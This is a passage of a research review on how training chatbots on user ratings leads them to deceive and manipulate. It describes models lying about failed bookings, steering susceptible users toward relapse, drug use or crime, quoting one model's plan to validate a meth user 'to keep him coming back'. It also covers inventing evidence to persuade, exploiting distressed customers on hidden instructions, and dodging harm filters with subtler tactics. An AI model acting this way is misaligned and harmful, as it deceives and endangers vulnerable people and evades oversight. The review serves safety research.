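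| Booking | A user wants a ticket or table, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Apparent success | To claim that the booking worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | A user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

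Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never got the same one twice. A simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10, and the score was the average rating, $\sum_k k\,P(k)$, where $P(k)$ is the probability that the simulated user assigned to rating $k$. In each round, the team treated the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-downs. It trained the chatbot on these with KTO, the method OPPO also used, and the updated chatbot wrote the replies for the next round. In early trials, the team used a form of expert iteration, which trains the chatbot to imitate only the best conversations. This led to similar behaviour, but more slowly and less reliably.

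The original chatbot behaved well in almost all conversations outside action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicines from work to pay for scratch cards. The trained chatbot called this borrowing and suggested how to avoid being noticed. The same shift occurred in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

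Some of these results follow from the design. If simulated users give high ratings to replies that permit them to drink, a model trained on those ratings will learn to give permission. It is more surprising that the chatbot's earlier safety training did so little to prevent this, since KTO can only reinforce replies that the model already produces by chance. The booking result depends less on the simulated users having unusual preferences. Any user who can't see the error is likely to be pleased by news of a successful booking, and will rate the reply before finding out that there is no ticket.

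### When one user in fifty is susceptible

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction probably don't want it to recommend a relapse. The team therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which only some users were susceptible, meaning they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot saw notes on each user, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

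Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect did not noticeably weaken as the share of susceptible users fell.

A simple calculation shows why a small share is enough. Suppose that harmful encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by $g$ and lowers anyone else's by $l$. If the available clues imply a probability $q$ that the user is susceptible, encouragement pays on average when

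$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

With $g = l$, the threshold is 50%. If a chatbot treated everyone alike, $q$ would be 2%, and it would get more reward by behaving well. Clear notes push $q$ close to 0 or 1, so the chatbot can get the extra reward from susceptible users and lose almost nothing with other users. The average rating barely changes, for the reason given earlier about rare harms.

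The team's selection of examples may also have helped. The published algorithm ranks all the conversations in a round together and keeps the top 6.25%. If the susceptible 2% gave the highest ratings, they could supply nearly a third of the positive examples.

In follow-up experiments, half the users were susceptible, and the team varied the clues that identified them. When the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes implied gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model more cautious at first. When the clues were faint, the chatbot struggled to distinguish users after a single message but did so easily after two exchanges. Removing a label such as "vulnerable" from a user's profile would therefore offer little protection,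 because the chatbot can use any other detail that correlates with favorable feedback.

Targeting was less precise when all users opened with the same message and the chatbot had to learn about them as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. If those rates held with 2% of users susceptible, more than nine in ten harmful conversations would involve people who had never rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the share of susceptible users. This is consistent with the formula above, in which a smaller share lowers $q$ whenever the clues are weak.

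The team also asked a chatbot trained on simulated users, 10% of whom were susceptible, to write out private reasoning before it replied. The reasoning included a plan to tell a man three days off methamphetamine that he needed a small dose. One stated motive was to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". When the notes described the same man as open to other ways of coping, the chatbot urged him not to relapse. When asked in general terms, it answered that recommending drug use is never excusable. These passages are weak evidence of intent, because the prompt strongly urged the chatbot to state its deepest motives and written reasoning can differ from what drives a reply. The difference between the two replies is stronger evidence, because only the notes had changed.

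### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm in therapy talk, even when such examples made up three-quarters of the data. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) later reused three of the four settings and concluded that safety training can make harmful behaviour more or less likely, depending on how the setting is designed.

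Filtering worked better, but not reliably. GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations and removed those it classified as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. The team tried a general instruction, written principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best.

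In the booking setting, filtering made the problem harder to detect. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage people from booking, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The judge let much of this behaviour through, even though it could see that the booking tool had failed and its instructions listed hidden errors as an example of deception. A filter removes only what the judge recognises, so training favours whichever of the remaining tactics users rate most highly.

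In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones. The harmful conversations that the judge failed to detect therefore can't fully explain the result. A conversation that slightly overpraises a bad decision may be acceptable by itself, but training on thousands of them can teach a model to praise bad decisions more strongly.

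Standard tests missed most of the damage. Scores on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language often did not change after training, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model. Chatbots also trained on safety data looked less harmful on these tests but were about as harmful as the others in therapy conversations.

The tests use quiz questions, requests for feedback on poems and arguments, and unfinished sentences, none of which resembles a conversation with a susceptible user. The trained behaviour carried over to some other settings, such as when a chatbot trained on action advice also lied about bookings. The tests therefore missed the harm because their prompts were unsuitable, not because the harm was confined to the training examples. Ready-made tests may not be enough for the sycophancy testing that OpenAI promised. Reading flagged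 replies from the training conversations worked better in the two settings where the harm was obvious.

### Tests on newer models

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, while acting as the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction over three exchanges, plus a small bonus for correct format. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the team could check whether the prosecutor had invented something. Checking this is difficult in open-ended chat.

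With a sceptical juror who started at 10% belief, training increased the average rise in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more when they later played a house seller and a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained in. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, so the models had other ways to persuade the juror, but the reward was the same whether they won a conviction honestly or with invented claims.

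Some of the invented claims were mistakes rather than deliberate lies. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising false claims, even when the team asked about them outside the trial. Extra training made them almost perfect at spotting invented claims but hardly changed how they argued. Defining the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, as did fine-tuning on 614 clean examples, but both effects faded during RL.

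A penalty in the reward lasted longer. Leaving out the format bonus, the new reward was

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 - 0.3\,n,$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's belief before and after the argument and $n$ is the number of different forbidden tactics used. A tactic now paid only if it raised the probability of conviction by more than 30 percentage points. After 200 training steps, the models used about 56% fewer forbidden tactics. Their persuasiveness rose by only 26% to 27%, far less than without the penalty. Starting from clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini gave a better result on both counts.

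The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. One possible reason is that $n$ counts kinds of tactic, so once a prosecutor has invented one claim, further inventions in that trial do not increase the penalty. The same Qwen model also played the juror, identified the forbidden tactics and supplied the penalty. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect misconduct that it failed to detect, as happened with the judge in the booking experiment.

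Current models can also target vulnerable people without any training on user feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant, with a hidden instruction to steer the customer towards an option that the model would not otherwise recommend. Each message from a customer in difficulty had a twin that differed by one sentence. One customer wrote that money was extremely tight, for instance, and the other that money was not an issue. The team measured targeting as

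$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal}}^{\text{vul}} - e_{\text{none}}^{\text{vul}}) - (e_{\text{goal}}^{\text{ctl}} - e_{\text{none}}^{\text{ctl}}),$$

where $e$ is the share of replies that use the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure, with or without the hidden goal, for vulnerable customers (vul) and their twins (ctl).

Fourteen of the models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 of them exploited customers' distress or money trouble. Across the nine open models, $\tau$ was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. The models did not exploit every weakness, since $\tau$ was slightly negative for customers who said they knew little about the subject. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, which shows that a capable model need not follow such instructions.

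This experiment tests obedience to a company, not the effect of a click reward, but it helps explain why filters struggle. Language models without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy when judging whether a reply exploited the customer, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

### Messages trained to win an audience

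In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience. The title refers to competitive success gained by sacrificing safe behaviour. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The prompts told them to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different characters, chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments.

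The table gives results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns show how many messages an automatic checker flagged, out of 1,024 new ones per setting.

| Setting and model | Gain | Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
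| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | | Populism | 26.69% | 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | | Populism | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.37% |

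The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which look much larger than the absolute changes. The most striking is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from about 17 flagged posts to 49. Under the first training method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, or about five more pitches in 1,024. If each set of messages is treated as an independent sample, only the rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts and the fall in Llama's are larger than chance would normally produce. But nine of the table's ten changes are increases, which is stronger evidence than most of the individual changes.

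The abstract also combines a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which come from different training runs. The sales figure comes from Llama trained only on choices, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and the deception figure comes from Llama trained on comments as well. The sales figure measures how often simulated shoppers preferred one pitch to another, not sales in the usual sense.

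### What the checker counted

GPT-4o flagged the messages, using a separate question for each fault. It counted a message as disinformation if the message included any number or quantity missing from the source. This test catches real errors, such as a post that gave 80 deaths in a bombing when the article's figure was at least 78. But it would also flag a correct figure taken from elsewhere and miss a false claim without a number. For populism, GPT-4o checked for charged phrases such as "take back", which a candidate may use without saying anything false.

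El and Zou compared the checker with human labels on 20 examples for each question. It did well on every question except unsafe encouragement, where it missed four of ten cases. But half of these examples were positive, while in the sales test the checker flagged only 1% to 3% of pitches. At such low rates, a few false alarms per thousand pitches would make up a large share of the flags, and ten clean examples per question are too few to detect an error rate that low.

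The flagged faults can't account for most of the models' success. The rate of misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if each additional false pitch had raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, the increase would explain less than 0.2 of the 5.9 points gained. For Qwen's posts, the same calculation explains at most 1.6 of 7.5 points. The rest presumably came from better or livelier writing. In sales and social media, a filter that removed flagged messages would therefore have reduced the gain only slightly, as long as it caught them before training led the models to subtler faults.

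El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by similar or larger margins than before. Misrepresentation and populism again rose on average, by 18% and 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Disinformation on social media rose in only one of the four training runs. The models could evidently win over this audience without most of the faults that had increased with the first.

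Real people also preferred the trained model's sales text. In a test with 38 participants and 49 products, they chose Llama's new descriptions over the old ones in 56.2% of 925 choices. The published significance test treats the choices as independent, so it understates the uncertainty. The result still supports the claim that text that appeals to simulated shoppers also appeals to real ones. But at the measured misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 new descriptions would have contained a misrepresentation, so the test gives almost no information on whether real shoppers reward false claims.

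### How realistic the users were

The simulated shoppers saw two pitches but not the original description, so they had little chance to catch a false claim. They couldn't tell, for example, that the listing for a watch case advertised as silicone didn't mention silicone. Real shoppers can read reviews and return the product, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might weaken the effect by punishing invented claims. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that GPT-4 tends to be more trusting than people, which would make false claims more effective in simulation than in a real shop.

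The main audience was also odd, since its members came from a dataset of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. A review by the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, calls the small number of personas a significant limitation.

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that always turn out well. They argue that this matters less because a chatbot can learn to target susceptible users even if they are a small minority. That is a good reply to the objection that most people would reject harmful advice. But they chose the 2% figure rather than measuring it, and their chatbot received far cleaner feedback than a real one would, because every simulated user rated every reply. If reactions were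 as rare as hearts at Meta, a million conversations with one reply each would include 20,000 with susceptible users but only about 20 reactions from them. A large company could still collect enough of these reactions over time, especially if susceptible users react more often than others.

Some circumstantial evidence comes from real products. Williams and colleagues note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to train on user feedback. Few companies disclose how they train their models, so these cases are not proof that the feedback was the cause.

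Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison of real and simulated users in *PRISM-X*. They fine-tuned a Llama model on ratings that people had given to chatbot replies in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people tried the models without knowing which was which. Participants rated the fine-tuned versions 4 to 6 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale. The fine-tuned versions also scored 0.5 points higher on a ten-point scale for sycophancy and 0.6 points higher for relationship-seeking behavior toward the user. Training on real preferences changed the model in the direction that the simulations would predict, but by much less. Tailoring added little in this study, as a version adapted to each person scored only 1.5 points higher than one trained on everyone's ratings together.

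Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in nearly the same order overall as the real ones, but they were much worse at predicting individual preferences. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read that person's conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and participants' own ratings matched their first choice 69% of the time. Simulated users also reacted more strongly than real ones to a model's position on the screen. They are therefore better at predicting how an average will change than which people a model will affect, and a company would need to know the latter to protect a susceptible 2%.

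Neither main experiment began with safeguards like those in some deployed systems, such as ByteDance's and Apple's additional rewards or Dianping's filter. El and Zou used no separate reward for truthfulness and relied on an instruction in the prompt. There was one outside safeguard when they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, because OpenAI's service rejected the election data, though it accepted the sales and social media data. However, they optimised only mildly, with a single pass over the better of two messages, whereas Baidu trained its models for several rounds.
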